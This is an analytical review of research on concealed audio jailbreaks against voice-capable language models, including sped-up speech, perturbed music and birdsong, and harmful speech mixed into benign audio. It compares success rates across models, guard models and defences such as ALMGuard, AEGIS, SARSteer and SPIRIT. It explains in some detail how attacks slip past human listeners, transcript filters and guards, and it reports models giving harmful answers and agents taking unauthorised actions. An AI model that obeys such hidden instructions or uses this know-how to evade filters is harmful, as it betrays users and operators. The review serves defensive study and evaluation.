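Individual sped-up recordings may have scored well above or below the average of 0.35. If Whisper transcribed half of them well enough to score 0.7 and garbled the rest so badly that they scored 0, the average would be 0.35, and a filter with a limit of 0.5 would block half the recordings. An attacker who can try several recordings needs only one to get through, so the spread of the scores matters more to her than the average.

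The weak adversary's score is lower mainly because the only offensive thing in his recording is one swear word. The recording tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give a rude refusal. With a limit of 0.5, an average recording of this kind would pass even without concealment, so he needs concealment mainly to keep the listening user from noticing.

### Why a low score doesn't mean people won't notice

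Chen and colleagues take a higher toxicity score to mean that the victim is more likely to notice the malicious intent, but two of their results cast doubt on this. The weak adversary's unconcealed attack scored only a little above 0.3, even though anyone would notice a strange voice ordering their smart speaker to swear at them. Of three earlier attacks they scored, VoiceJailbreak had the highest toxicity, at 0.78, although listeners had called it harmful least often.

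The score also depends only on the transcribed words. A burst of static that everyone in the room noticed would score near 0 if Whisper transcribed it as "thank you".

Some evidence suggests that speech recognisers and people struggle with fast speech in similar ways. In the *AIx Speed* experiment, people transcribed English sentences played at various speeds, up to twice the original. Above normal speed, the accuracy of people and recognisers fell together, and *AI-Guided Learning* reports a correlation of 0.99. *AIx Speed* cited this to justify using a recogniser instead of human listeners to choose playback speeds.

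A correlation of 0.99 shows only that the two sets of results changed together. The recognisers could have made three times as many errors as the people at every speed, and the correlation could have been the same. The experiment included only four speeds above normal, and two sets of results that decline steadily over four points will almost always correlate strongly. When the researchers slowed the sentences down, the recognisers got worse but the people hardly did. Nobody in the experiment heard speech at triple speed, the speed at which Chen and colleagues got their lowest score for spoken requests.

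Whisper also responds differently from people to finer changes in timing. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), a particular way of varying the pace within a sentence helped non-native listeners tell similar words apart but barely helped Whisper. Whisper did best when the researchers slowed the whole sentence, which cut its error rate on the test words from 21.4% to 16.4%.

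A speech recogniser can miss words that a person would catch. The toxicity score then falls even though people nearby can still understand the request, so the attack appears better hidden than it is.

### Checking the answer

A filter can also check the model's reply, which is in ordinary words however the request was hidden. Many models reply in text, so the filter doesn't need speech recognition.

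Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-Guard-3, a guard model from Meta that reads a request together with the reply and labels them safe or unsafe. For the strong adversary, they counted how many successful attacks the guard caught and how many failed ones it flagged. The last column of the table gives the share of attempts that failed, calculated from the attack's success rates against the model Qwen2-Audio. Those rates match the overall accuracy they report for the guard.

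| Kind of attack | Successful attacks caught | Failed attacks flagged | Share of attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 99.9% | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| Sped-up speech | 99.5% | 85.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmless speech | 100% | 100% | 32.5% |
| Sound effects | 97.7% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Music | 94.3% | 72.9% | 11.8% |

The guard caught nearly every successful attack, including those with no harmful words in the recording. But it also flagged between half and all of the failed ones. It flagged every attempt that used harmless speech, so catching all the successful ones there doesn't show that it can distinguish a harmful reply from a safe one.

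Some of the false alarm rates are based on very few cases. Chen and colleagues tried each of 50 harmful requests up to ten times, so each row covers at most 500 attempts. The 50% false alarm rate for sound effects therefore comes from at most 28 failed attempts, several of which may repeat the same request. Chen and colleagues say 5% to 20% of attempts failed, but for harmless speech the share must have been about a third.

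These false alarms would also do less damage than one might expect from the percentages. Some of the flagged replies began by agreeing to write a threatening letter but then gave no letter, so blocking them deprives nobody of anything useful. An operator needs to know how often the guard would block ordinary users with ordinary questions, which can't be measured from failed jailbreaks.

The catch rates might also be lower in practice. Llama-Guard-3 checks both the request and the reply, but it accepts only text. If it received the harmful request as text, that alone could have triggered it. An operator whose user uploads a recording of rain has no such text and would have to rely on the reply.

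The guard detected none of the weak adversary's attacks, whichever carrier was used. Chen and colleagues think the single swear word in the refusal is too weak a cue for the guard, and they reported the weakness to Meta. But the reply, which isn't dangerous in itself, is an attack because the user asked about something else and deserved an answer. A guard that screens for dangerous content doesn't check whether the user's question was answered.

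A simple list of swear words would stop this reply, but not the false medical advice or the promise of quick riches that Chen and colleagues also tried to produce, because neither needs offensive language. A filter could catch those only by judging whether the advice is true and whether it answers the question.

The newspaper's problem is easier because it knows the quiz answer and can search each reply for it until evening. A general guard model would not flag a reply that gives the answer away. The search works the same way whichever carrier the reader uses, but she could still get round it by having the model spell the answer backwards or give a heavy hint.

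### Filters that work on the sound itself

A filter can also examine the audio directly. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SACRED-Bench, a test set for cases where the words alone don't convey the full meaning. The researchers mixed harmful material with harmless material using ordinary recordings, without computing perturbations, and paired each clip with a typed question that seemed innocent by itself.

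For the dialogues, the question might be how to make the device the two speakers mentioned. For the other two kinds of mixture, the question was about the clip, for example whether it was suitable for a five-year-old. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and against SALMONN-Guard, the guard model Yang and colleagues trained.

| Mixture | Clips | What counted as success | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
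|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | 400 | The model didn't flag the clip | 37.25% | 12.93% |
| Harmless speech over sounds from adult, violent or criminal videos | 1,364 | The model didn't flag the clip | 88.56% | 5.16% |
| A conversation containing harmful instructions | 717 | The model did anything but refuse | 63.93% | 14.08% |

For 71% of the clips, then, a successful attack meant only that the model failed to recognise harmful audio. That is a serious fault in a filter, but it is different from giving someone dangerous instructions. Only the conversations tested whether the model would give a harmful answer, and even there a confused answer counted as a success. When Yang and colleagues counted harmful and confused answers separately, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer in 55.12% of the conversations and misunderstood 8.81%.

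Yang and colleagues give Gemini's overall rate as 66% and report that the guard reduces it to about 20%, but their results table lists 11.32% for the guard. The paper's stated method, which weights each kind of mixture by its number of clips, gives about 73% for Gemini and 9% for the guard, so neither overall figure in the table matches it. A second measure in the table, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, agrees with the recalculated figures. The guard lowers the rate substantially by any of these figures, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

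Two human listeners, one of them an author of the paper, detected the harmful content in 98% of the sampled recordings with overlapping speech and 96% of those with background sounds. SACRED-Bench therefore tests nearly the reverse of what the quiz reader wants, since a bystander would notice the harmful content that the model misses.

Gemini could also make out most of the overlapping speech. When Yang and colleagues asked it to describe those clips, it described both voices or refused to describe one on safety grounds in 93% of cases. Yet when asked whether the clips were suitable, it failed to flag 37% of them. A model can evidently recover the words from a mixture without treating them as harmful. In a separate test on 100 clips, speeding up the harmful voice raised the success rate from 42% to 61%.

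SALMONN-Guard is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which missed nearly all the mixed speech and background sounds. Yang and colleagues trained it further on about 10,000 examples, most of them harmful. They drew the training and test requests from different sources, so the test requests were new to the guard, but it had trained on the same three kinds of mixture. Most of its remaining failures on the conversations were misunderstandings, and it gave a harmful answer in only 2.15% of the conversations.

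The guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips, so its true false-alarm rate on clips of that kind is unlikely to exceed 1%. This is encouraging, since a guard could score well on harmful clips by flagging everything. But the harmless clips seem to have been easy. Qwen2-Audio, which flagged none of the harmful mixtures, wrongly flagged only 1.25% of the harmless clips, and no model exceeded 5%. A harder test would include harmless clips that resemble harmful ones, such as a news report about a shooting or a siren in a film. The 400 clips were also used only with the questions about suitability, so they don't show whether the guard would refuse harmless questions about harmless conversations, although Yang and colleagues gave it extra training on conversations alone.

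Yang and colleagues also tested the guard on two sets of attacks that it had not trained on. One contained 246 recordings from an earlier jailbreak method called speech insertion, and none succeeded. The other applied 18 kinds of edit, like those Cheng and colleagues used, to 100 recordings, and 3% succeeded. Without the extra training, the underlying model had let through 23% of the first set and 33% of the second. The guard's training therefore generalized beyond the three mixtures. But neither set included new ways of mixing harmful and harmless sound, or a computed perturbation in birdsong or music.

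AudioGuard checks both the sound of a recording and its transcript. Its sound detector scores each recording for every item on a fixed list of warning signs, such as gunfire or a celebrity's voice. The operator sets rules that can combine these scores with the results of the transcript check.

AudioGuard was right 87.6% of the time on clips of harmful sounds without speech, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio. A separate comparison in the same paper gives lower figures for all three on these clips, although the two measures should agree. AudioGuard leads in both. Kang and colleagues kept harmful clips in their test set only if ordinary transcript moderation had missed them, so the set can't be used to measure how often such moderation fails in general.

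Birdsong with a perturbation contains none of the sounds on AudioGuard's list. The detector might correctly label it as birdsong, while the transcript filter receives an empty line or a "thank you". AudioGuard reached 95.3% accuracy on AdvWave's perturbed recordings, but those still contain the spoken request.

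## Does concealed audio work on the models people use?

To succeed, a concealed recording must get past listeners and filters and still get the model to answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, concealed recordings worked about as well as unconcealed ones on most of the open models they tested, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. There is much less evidence about commercial voice assistants. Chen and colleagues tested one, GPT-4o-Audio, but only with unconcealed attacks.

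### Two counts from ten tries

Some models' output is partly random, so the same recording may work once and fail the next time. Chen and colleagues therefore tried each prompt ten times. They report the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

The two figures can be far apart. Suppose the quiz reader makes two recordings, and one gets the answer ten times out of ten while the other gets it only once. Eleven of her 20 attempts succeeded, or 55%, but the share of prompts is 100%. With ten tries each, the two counts always satisfy

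share of prompts ÷ 10 ≤ share of attempts ≤ share of prompts

The share of prompts that succeed at least once matters for a user who can keep trying at home. A bystander with a loudspeaker usually gets one chance per question, so the share of attempts that succeed better indicates what he can achieve.

### Results on open models

Chen and colleagues ran their largest test on all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. The test used the strong adversary, so an attempt succeeded if a classifier judged the answer harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, and its last row averages the eight models.

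| Model | Year of its paper | No concealment | Sped-up speech | Harmless speech | Sound effects | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaSM | 2023 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 86.7% |
| BLSP | 2023 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-Audio | 2023 | 72.7% | 81.8% | 72.5% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| SALMONN | 2024 | 88.5% | 83.5% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2024 | 86.7% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
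| Mini-Omni | 2024 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 2024 | 62.5% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 54.1% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 2024 | 42.3% | 45.7% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 70.3% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

On average, concealment lowered the attack success rate by between one and six percentage points. The drop was larger on SALMONN, where harmless speech and sound effects each lowered the rate by about 18 points. On Qwen-Audio, sound effects raised it by 14 points.

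Success depended much more on the model than on the carrier. With music, success rates ranged from 44.9% on Mini-Omni to 86.9% on Qwen2-Audio. Chen and colleagues think the safety training of the underlying language model explains much of the variation, and point out that LLaMA-Omni uses a Llama model with strict safeguards. But the rate can also be low because a model writes poor answers, since a muddled reply to a harmful request may not count as harmful.

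Replaying the same recording helps an attacker on some models but not on others. On Mini-Omni, fewer than half the attempts succeeded, but between 74% and 81% of prompts worked at least once in ten tries. On LLaMA-Omni and BLSP, the share of attempts that succeeded was the same as the share of prompts that worked at least once, for every kind of recording. A recording that failed once on those models failed all ten times, so an attacker would have to make a new one.

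### Requests that needed no attack

Chen and colleagues left out requests that a model had answered without any attack. This is sensible, because the attack wasn't needed to get those answers, but in a smaller test with 50 of the requests it left very few to test on some models. In one set of experiments, every result for SALMONN is a multiple of one thirtieth, as would happen if three requests were tried ten times each. SALMONN had apparently answered the other 47 when someone read them aloud. The results for Qwen-Audio are consistent with eight remaining requests.

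Unconcealed attacks on SALMONN scored 100% in the smaller test and 88.5% in the test with 520 requests. The 100% figure seems to depend on those three requests. On Qwen2-Audio, harmless speech trailed sound effects by 27 points in the smaller test and by six points in the larger one.

If the newspaper ran its quiz on a model with safeguards this weak, the reader might get the answer just by asking. She would need a perturbation mainly to replace her question with birdsong, so that nobody could hear what she was asking.

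### Near-perfect scores for the weak adversary

The weak adversary did even better, succeeding in every attempt on seven of the eight models, with or without concealment, and in 86% to 89% of attempts on LLaSM. These figures are less alarming than they look, because an attempt counted as a success if the model's reply began with one fixed, rude refusal to answer.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this is easier than getting harmful help. The perturbation has to produce only one short sentence, whereas the strong adversary needs a detailed answer that fits a particular request. Developers also train models to refuse well-known harmful requests, but rarely train them to resist instructions to swear at a user who has asked an ordinary question. Some of the recordings worked even before Chen and colleagues added a perturbation.

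The attacker in these tests also had information that a real weak adversary lacks, because Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation for the same question they tested it on. When they tried perturbations made for a single question on other questions, the success rate on Qwen-Audio fell to nearly zero. Universal perturbations, which they computed from several questions at once, give a more realistic result, with a success rate of at least 73%.

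That result comes only from Qwen-Audio, which may be unusually easy to attack this way. Chen and colleagues compared universal and separate perturbations on more models, but only for the strong adversary and without concealment. On Qwen-Audio, universal perturbations succeeded in 90.0% of attempts and separate ones in 82.5%. Universal perturbations did much worse on the other models, succeeding in 32.0% of attempts on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 83.6% for separate ones, and 30.0% on BLSP, compared with 69.2%. The weak adversary's success rate could also drop on Qwen2-Audio and BLSP.

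Chen and colleagues also tried to make Qwen-Audio produce the insult, the false medical advice and other fixed sentences, this time concealing the attacks with speech at triple speed. Each of the nine sentences, including the original refusal, appeared in at least 88% of attempts.

How harmful a success is depends on the sentence the model was made to say. For the category "leakage of sensitive information", the model only had to begin its reply with "The phone number you just provided is". The test didn't check whether the model went on to reveal a number. The attack also got the model to give false medical advice in 98% of attempts, which could injure a user who believed it.

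### Playing the attack in a room

Attackers can upload a file to some services, but to reach a smart speaker or a kiosk they have to play the sound aloud. Chen and colleagues tested attacks this way, without concealing any of them, in a room ten metres long and four wide, with an air conditioner running and people talking outside. They played the user's question through one loudspeaker and the weak adversary's sound through another, and recorded both with a phone.

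The ranges below cover the same eight open models. The distance is from the phone to each of the two loudspeakers, which are on opposite sides of it.

| Distance | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of prompts that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66% to 84% | 94% to 100% |
| 2 metres | 40% to 68% | 40% to 92% |
| 3 metres | 22% to 44% | 30% to 70% |

Chen and colleagues had computed these perturbations to withstand the echoes of many different rooms. Without that precaution, the weak adversary's sound never worked on Qwen-Audio, even with no limit on the perturbation's loudness, because playing it more loudly doesn't undo the damage from echoes.

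The strong adversary's attack also survived playback. From two metres away, 88% of his prompts worked at least once on Qwen-Audio.

A smart speaker might give different results from the phone, since its maker chooses the microphones and may clean up the sound before the model receives it. The results also come from a single room, and an attacker can't always get within a metre of the device.

Concealment could make an attack less likely to work when played aloud in a room. Speeding up speech brings the syllables closer together, so the echo of one overlaps more of the next. Attacks hidden in music or birdsong depend entirely on the perturbation, because the recording contains no spoken instruction. An unconcealed attack does contain one, and the model may still follow it if the room weakens the perturbation. Neither the main paper nor its supplement reports playing a concealed attack in a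 room, so whether these differences matter in practice is an open question.

### Why a closed model is harder to attack

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change to each audio sample would affect the chance that the model begins its reply with the chosen words, and therefore which way to adjust every sample at once. Without a copy, the attacker can only submit recordings and observe the replies. Even a short recording has tens of thousands of samples, so testing changes one sample at a time is impractical.

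Chen and colleagues' method also doesn't work directly on models that turn sound into tokens, even when their makers publish them. A slight change to a sample usually leaves the token the same, so the calculation doesn't indicate which way to adjust the sample.

That leaves transfer attacks, which use a perturbation computed on another model. They work to the extent that the two models respond to sound similarly, but the perturbation may exploit quirks of the first model that the second doesn't share.

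Chen and colleagues tested the strong adversary's transfer attacks without concealment, using the smaller set of requests. On Mini-Omni, recordings made for the model itself succeeded in 40.3% of attempts, while those made for seven other models succeeded in 11.0% to 20.3%. The loss was far greater on Qwen2-Audio, where success fell from 83.6% to at most 1.8%. Recordings made for Qwen-Audio, from the same family, never worked on it. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen2-Audio's makers trained it partly on private data, though they didn't test that explanation.

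Transfer attacks on the two models that use audio tokens succeeded in 1.4% to 5.0% of attempts against SpeechGPT and 14.8% to 37.0% against ICHIGO. Using audio tokens therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it forces attackers to rely on transfer attacks.

If the newspaper runs an open model, the quiz reader can download the same one and compute her perturbation on it. If the newspaper pays for a closed service, she has to guess which open model behaves most like that service's model.

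### The test on GPT-4o-Audio

Chen and colleagues also sent recordings made on each of the eight open models to GPT-4o-Audio. The strong adversary never succeeded. The researchers think this is probably because of OpenAI's safety training and its filters on inputs and outputs, but an outsider can't tell which of these stopped a given request.

A score of zero doesn't make the model immune, since Cheng and colleagues got some harmful answers from GPT-4o with ordinary edits alone.

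The weak adversary got the rude refusal from GPT-4o-Audio for 13% to 34% of prompts, depending on which open model supplied the recording. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt is probably lower. By the inequality above, it is between 1.3% and 13% for recordings from the least effective open model, and between 3.4% and 34% for those from the most effective.

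In one published example, the spoken order alone failed, and GPT-4o-Audio answered the user's question correctly. When Chen and colleagues added the perturbation, GPT-4o-Audio gave the refusal instead. The perturbation evidently made the difference, even though it came from another model.

These recordings contained the order at normal speed, so anyone nearby could hear it. Chen and colleagues report no concealed version of the attack on GPT-4o-Audio, in the supplement or elsewhere. Concealing it with music or birdsong would probably lower the success rate, because if the perturbation worked less well on a new model, the recording would contain no spoken order to compensate. Sped-up speech would still contain the order, but the new model would have to understand the faster speech.

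### Newer voice models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the voice models people use have changed since then. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 for developers who build voice products, and GPT-Live followed in July.

OpenAI tested GPT-Live's safety with two sets of spoken prompts. It took the first from real conversations that users had agreed to share, picking cases that the previous voice models had handled badly. The second consisted of difficult requests that OpenAI wrote based on its safety policies and converted to speech. The new models matched or outperformed the old ones on nearly everything. On the real conversations, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the larger model, and the score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95 in the smaller one, but OpenAI found neither drop statistically significant.

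These tests measure how the models respond to what people say, so they don't cover perturbations added to recordings such as birdsong. OpenAI's red teamers did try audio-specific perturbations, but the system card doesn't describe them or give their success rate. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for the problems the red teamers found. It names sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm as priorities, so it's unclear how well the models resist altered sound.

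GPT-Live also differs from the models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments because it can pass harder work to another OpenAI model, which has its own safety training. An attacker who wants detailed forbidden instructions might therefore have to get past both models. The weak adversary's rude refusal doesn't require the second model, so this arrangement would protect users less against him.

GPT-Live listens continuously and can keep listening while it speaks. Chen and colleagues expect that such a model would take in the attacker's sound even after it had started to answer. If they are right, the attacker doesn't need to time the sound as carefully. But the user might hear the start of a normal reply before the attack changed it, which would make the interference easier to notice.

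Google's model cards for its voice models give less detail about safety tests. For known limitations of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. In its August card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, Google DeepMind (2026) lists automated tests, human evaluations and reviews before release, and refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation. Outsiders can't tell from such general descriptions how often a perturbed recording would succeed.

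Independent researchers have found weaknesses in several models, though usually with recordings that a listener would understand. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested leading models with 1,495 spoken attacks in ten categories of prohibited content, and no model resisted consistently. Small changes to the sound made the models significantly less safe. The researchers deliberately preserved the meaning of each request, so their results provide little evidence about concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on SACRED-Bench also provide little evidence about it, because people noticed nearly all the harmful content.

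Such results can't simply be combined into a ranking of models because the studies use settings too different for direct comparison, as *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) points out.

The strongest evidence that hidden audio can affect commercial products comes from a different kind of attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*, an April 2026 paper by a separate team, Chen, Wang and colleagues, reported that hidden audio instructions worked on 13 models, with average success rates of 79% to 96%, and made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions. An agent that runs a search or sends an email for an attacker may cause harm without saying anything its safety training forbids, so these results don't show that the same products would give dangerous instructions in response to music.

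### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these results come from tests by researchers or developers. Chen and colleagues' examples of a malicious household member and an attacker beside an information kiosk are hypothetical. OpenAI monitors GPT-Live partly to measure how common abuse is, but its system card gives no figures for attacks with altered audio.

A successful attack might never be discovered. A user who plays a recording of rain to get forbidden instructions from an assistant has no reason to report it. The victim of a weak adversary may complain that the assistant was rude without mentioning the birdsong that played just before it replied. An operator who keeps only transcripts would then find an ordinary question followed by an insult, and no sign that anyone had tampered with the sound.

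## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

The newspaper could stop every attack on its voice quiz by having the model refuse everybody. A useful defence has to block attackers without turning other readers away, so researchers also measure the benign refusal rate, which some of them call over-refusal:

benign refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

The result depends heavily on which harmless requests researchers choose. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to get an official bank statement rather than a fake one. The model refused 21.6% of them, compared with 1.23% of the requests in a general test of audio skills.

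An operator can filter requests and replies, alter the incoming sound, add written instructions, intervene in the model's calculations or train the model further. Luo and colleagues consider defences less developed than attacks. Researchers have tested most defences on recordings in which someone speaks the harmful request clearly, so the evidence on concealed attacks comes mainly from Chen and colleagues.

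### Altering the sound

A perturbation works because its samples have particular values, so an operator can try to disrupt it by changing every recording slightly. MP3 and AAC compression discard fine detail, while added noise shifts each sample by a random amount. These changes could help against all four kinds of concealment, since they all use a perturbation. They should matter most for harmless speech, sound effects and music, where the attack depends entirely on the perturbation. Sped-up speech still contains the request after these changes, so the model may still answer it.

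Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of compression and white noise. The strong adversary succeeded less often, especially with noise, but over 20% of his prompts still worked at least once in ten tries. The weak adversary's success rate stayed above 90%, whether counted by attempts or by prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that even a damaged perturbation affects the answer because these models accept such varied input and can give such varied replies. Some of the weak adversary's recordings also worked without any perturbation. Compression can't remove a spoken order, but this wouldn't explain a success with birdsong, which contains no words.

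Added noise also makes the model worse at understanding ordinary users. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SPIRIT* by testing Qwen2-Audio on recordings of people reading aloud. The word error rate rose from 2.64% to 7.25% at the lowest of three noise levels and to 27.88% at the highest. On a second set of recordings, it rose from 5.25% to between 21.30% and 58.10%.

Removing noise did much less damage, with a word error rate of 3.40% on the easier set. It also raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. But these attacks added a perturbation to a plainly spoken request, and Qwen2-Audio refused every such request when the recording was clean. A noise-removal program might not remove a perturbation in music if it processed it as part of the tune.

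Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, use a perturbation as a defence. They compute one fixed pattern that makes a model more likely to refuse jailbreaks, and add it to every recording the model receives. They add it to the spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. To spare ordinary speech, they change only the bands with the highest ratio of

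effect on refusing jailbreaks ÷ effect on recognising speech

Jin and colleagues report that the pattern cut the average success rate of attacks designed for audio models to 4.6% across four models. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate was 3.1% for AdvWave and 0.5% for Gupta and colleagues' attack.

They also offer a mathematical argument that the defence will work on new attacks. If they measure the average loss, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the model is from refusing, on n examples, then with 95% confidence the true average is higher by at most

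√(ln(40) ÷ 2n)

With 1,000 examples, that is about 0.04. But the proof assumes that future attacks and the examples are drawn at random from the same pool. An attacker who invents a new kind of carrier breaks that assumption. The formula also holds only for a pattern chosen before seeing the examples, but ALMGuard computes its pattern from them.

### Adding instructions

Chen and colleagues also tested two kinds of written instruction on Qwen2-Audio. One was a safety reminder to respond responsibly. The other was a set of example refusals, each paired with a harmful question. The table shows the share of prompts that still succeeded at least once in ten tries.

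| Recording | Strong adversary, no defence | Reminder | Examples | Weak adversary, no defence | Reminder | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 90.0% | 63.7% | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sped-up speech | 88.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless speech | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Sound effects | 96.0% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 100% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
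| Music | 96.0% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 100% | 42.9% | 22.9% |

The weak adversary lost most of his success with harmless speech, sound effects or music, but none with sped-up speech. Chen and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the recording contains his spoken order to give a rude refusal. Qwen2-Audio doesn't seem to treat one swear word as irresponsible, so the reminder doesn't stop it from following the order. The example refusals all concern dangerous requests, unlike this order.

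This explains why the instructions fail against a spoken order, but less clearly why they work when there isn't one. The order may defeat the reminder partly because it tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which include the reminder. A perturbation that has to work alone may also be more fragile. If the attacker computed it for a model without the reminder, the extra text changes the conditions it was designed for, and there are no spoken words for the model to follow if the perturbation fails. In that case, unrelated text might work as well as a reminder to behave responsibly.

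Replacing the request made less difference for the strong adversary. The reminder lowered the strong adversary's success by 53 percentage points with sound effects, but only by 28 with music and 25 with harmless speech, close to the 26 without concealment. The unconcealed recordings contain an openly harmful request for the reminder to act on.

Some of the differences between carriers could be chance, because the samples appear to be small. The weak adversary's percentages are consistent with 50 questions for harmless speech, but only 30 for sound effects and 35 for music.

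These results cover only attacks, not how the defences affect other users. Lin and colleagues measured that effect on Qwen2-Audio for two other safety prompts, both borrowed from models that process images. One raised the refusal rate from 62.0% to 75.6% for harmful requests, and from 21.6% to 36.0% for harmless requests that resembled them. The other raised the two rates to 90.0% and 63.6%. In the general audio test, the model still refused less than 3% of requests. Most users would therefore notice little, but the model might refuse someone whose harmless request resembles a harmful one.

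### Does the model miss the danger or answer anyway?

A model could answer a harmful request because it fails to detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but still doesn't refuse. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these happens in six models.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called its internal state. Liao and colleagues collected harmful recordings that had led the model to answer unsafely and harmless recordings that it had answered safely. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the internal state alone, then tested it on new recordings. They measured performance as the chance that a probe gives a random harmful recording a higher risk score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is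 perfect.

Liao and colleagues also estimated how close each layer was to a refusal. They converted each layer's state into probabilities for the next piece of text, as if the model ended at that layer. They then added up the probabilities for the pieces that usually begin a refusal, and averaged the total over the whole reply.

In Qwen2-Audio, the probes distinguished the recordings increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the probability of a refusal stayed near zero through the last layer. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models retain information about the risk but fail to turn it into a refusal.

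The low probability of refusal is unsurprising, because Liao and colleagues chose recordings that the model had answered. The probes are more informative, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses. It might also pick up some other difference between the two groups, such as the voices or the length of the recordings. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are only proxies.

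Their defence, AEGIS, uses this information to trigger a refusal. A small network called a gate reads the state of a middle layer and gives a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, small add-on networks change the later layers:

new state = old state + α × g × correction

Training produces the correction. Its strength, set by α, increases in steps until the model meets a criterion for refusing. The original model stays unchanged.

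Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on three collections of spoken jailbreaks, including one from SACRED-Bench. AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers across the six models from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when its training left out the collection being tested. Without that training data, Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the recordings in one collection and 13.2% in another.

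Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal, but Voxtral Small's rate rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. The gate limited the increase for Qwen2-Audio to 5.3 points, compared with 21.9 points in a version that applied the correction to every request.

The gate might catch sped-up requests, since Cheng and colleagues' plots suggest that Qwen2-Audio's later layers treat fast and normal speech alike. Recordings of rain or music contain no harmful request to detect, though the perturbation may leave a trace of the subject it steers the model towards. The three collections consist of speech, so the results don't show whether the gate would catch attacks hidden in rain or music.

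### Steering and patching

SARSteer also changes the internal state, but it adds the same direction for every request. In text models, researchers can find such a direction by subtracting the average state for harmful requests from the average for safe ones. When Lin and colleagues tried this with speech, attacks succeeded more often. The states for harmful and safe spoken requests were far apart in every layer, whereas those for written requests overlapped in the early layers and separated later. They suspect that this gap makes the direction meaningless for speech.

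They therefore took the direction from written refusals, such as "I cannot assist with that", and removed the part it shared with harmless requests. They report that the model then refused harmful requests more often and still answered harmless ones. Since the direction comes from text, it doesn't depend on the carrier, but a strong enough perturbation in the opposite direction could still outweigh it.

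Djanibekov and colleagues instead try to undo the effect of the perturbation. Their method, SPIRIT, finds the parts of the model that react most strongly to the perturbation and replaces their values with those from a clean version of the recording. It stopped up to 99% of attacks. When they replaced 5% of the values in the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, its ordinary answers remained about as useful, scoring 6.80 out of 10 compared with 6.77.

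However, when they measured how many attacks failed, they used the original recording as the clean version. An operator wouldn't have that recording and would have to make a clean version by removing noise, as they did when they measured usefulness. Their scoring could also count a meaningless reply as a success for the defence.

If the method worked on a perturbed recording of rain, the model would respond as it would to rain alone. With sped-up speech, the clean version still contains the harmful question, so the model would have to rely on its own training to refuse.

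### Further training

An operator can also retrain the model. This could work against any kind of concealment that the training examples cover, but it takes more data and computing power than a written reminder. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training method raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.88% on average.

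Liao and colleagues retrained several of these defences on their own data and compared them on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns of figures show the share of unsafe answers on Song and colleagues' spoken attacks, part of the JALMBench benchmark, and part of SACRED-Bench. The last column shows the change in the refusal rate for harmless requests, in percentage points.

| Defence | Song and colleagues' attacks | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in harmless refusals |
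|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 0 |
| Safety prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 |
| Transcription with Whisper | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 |
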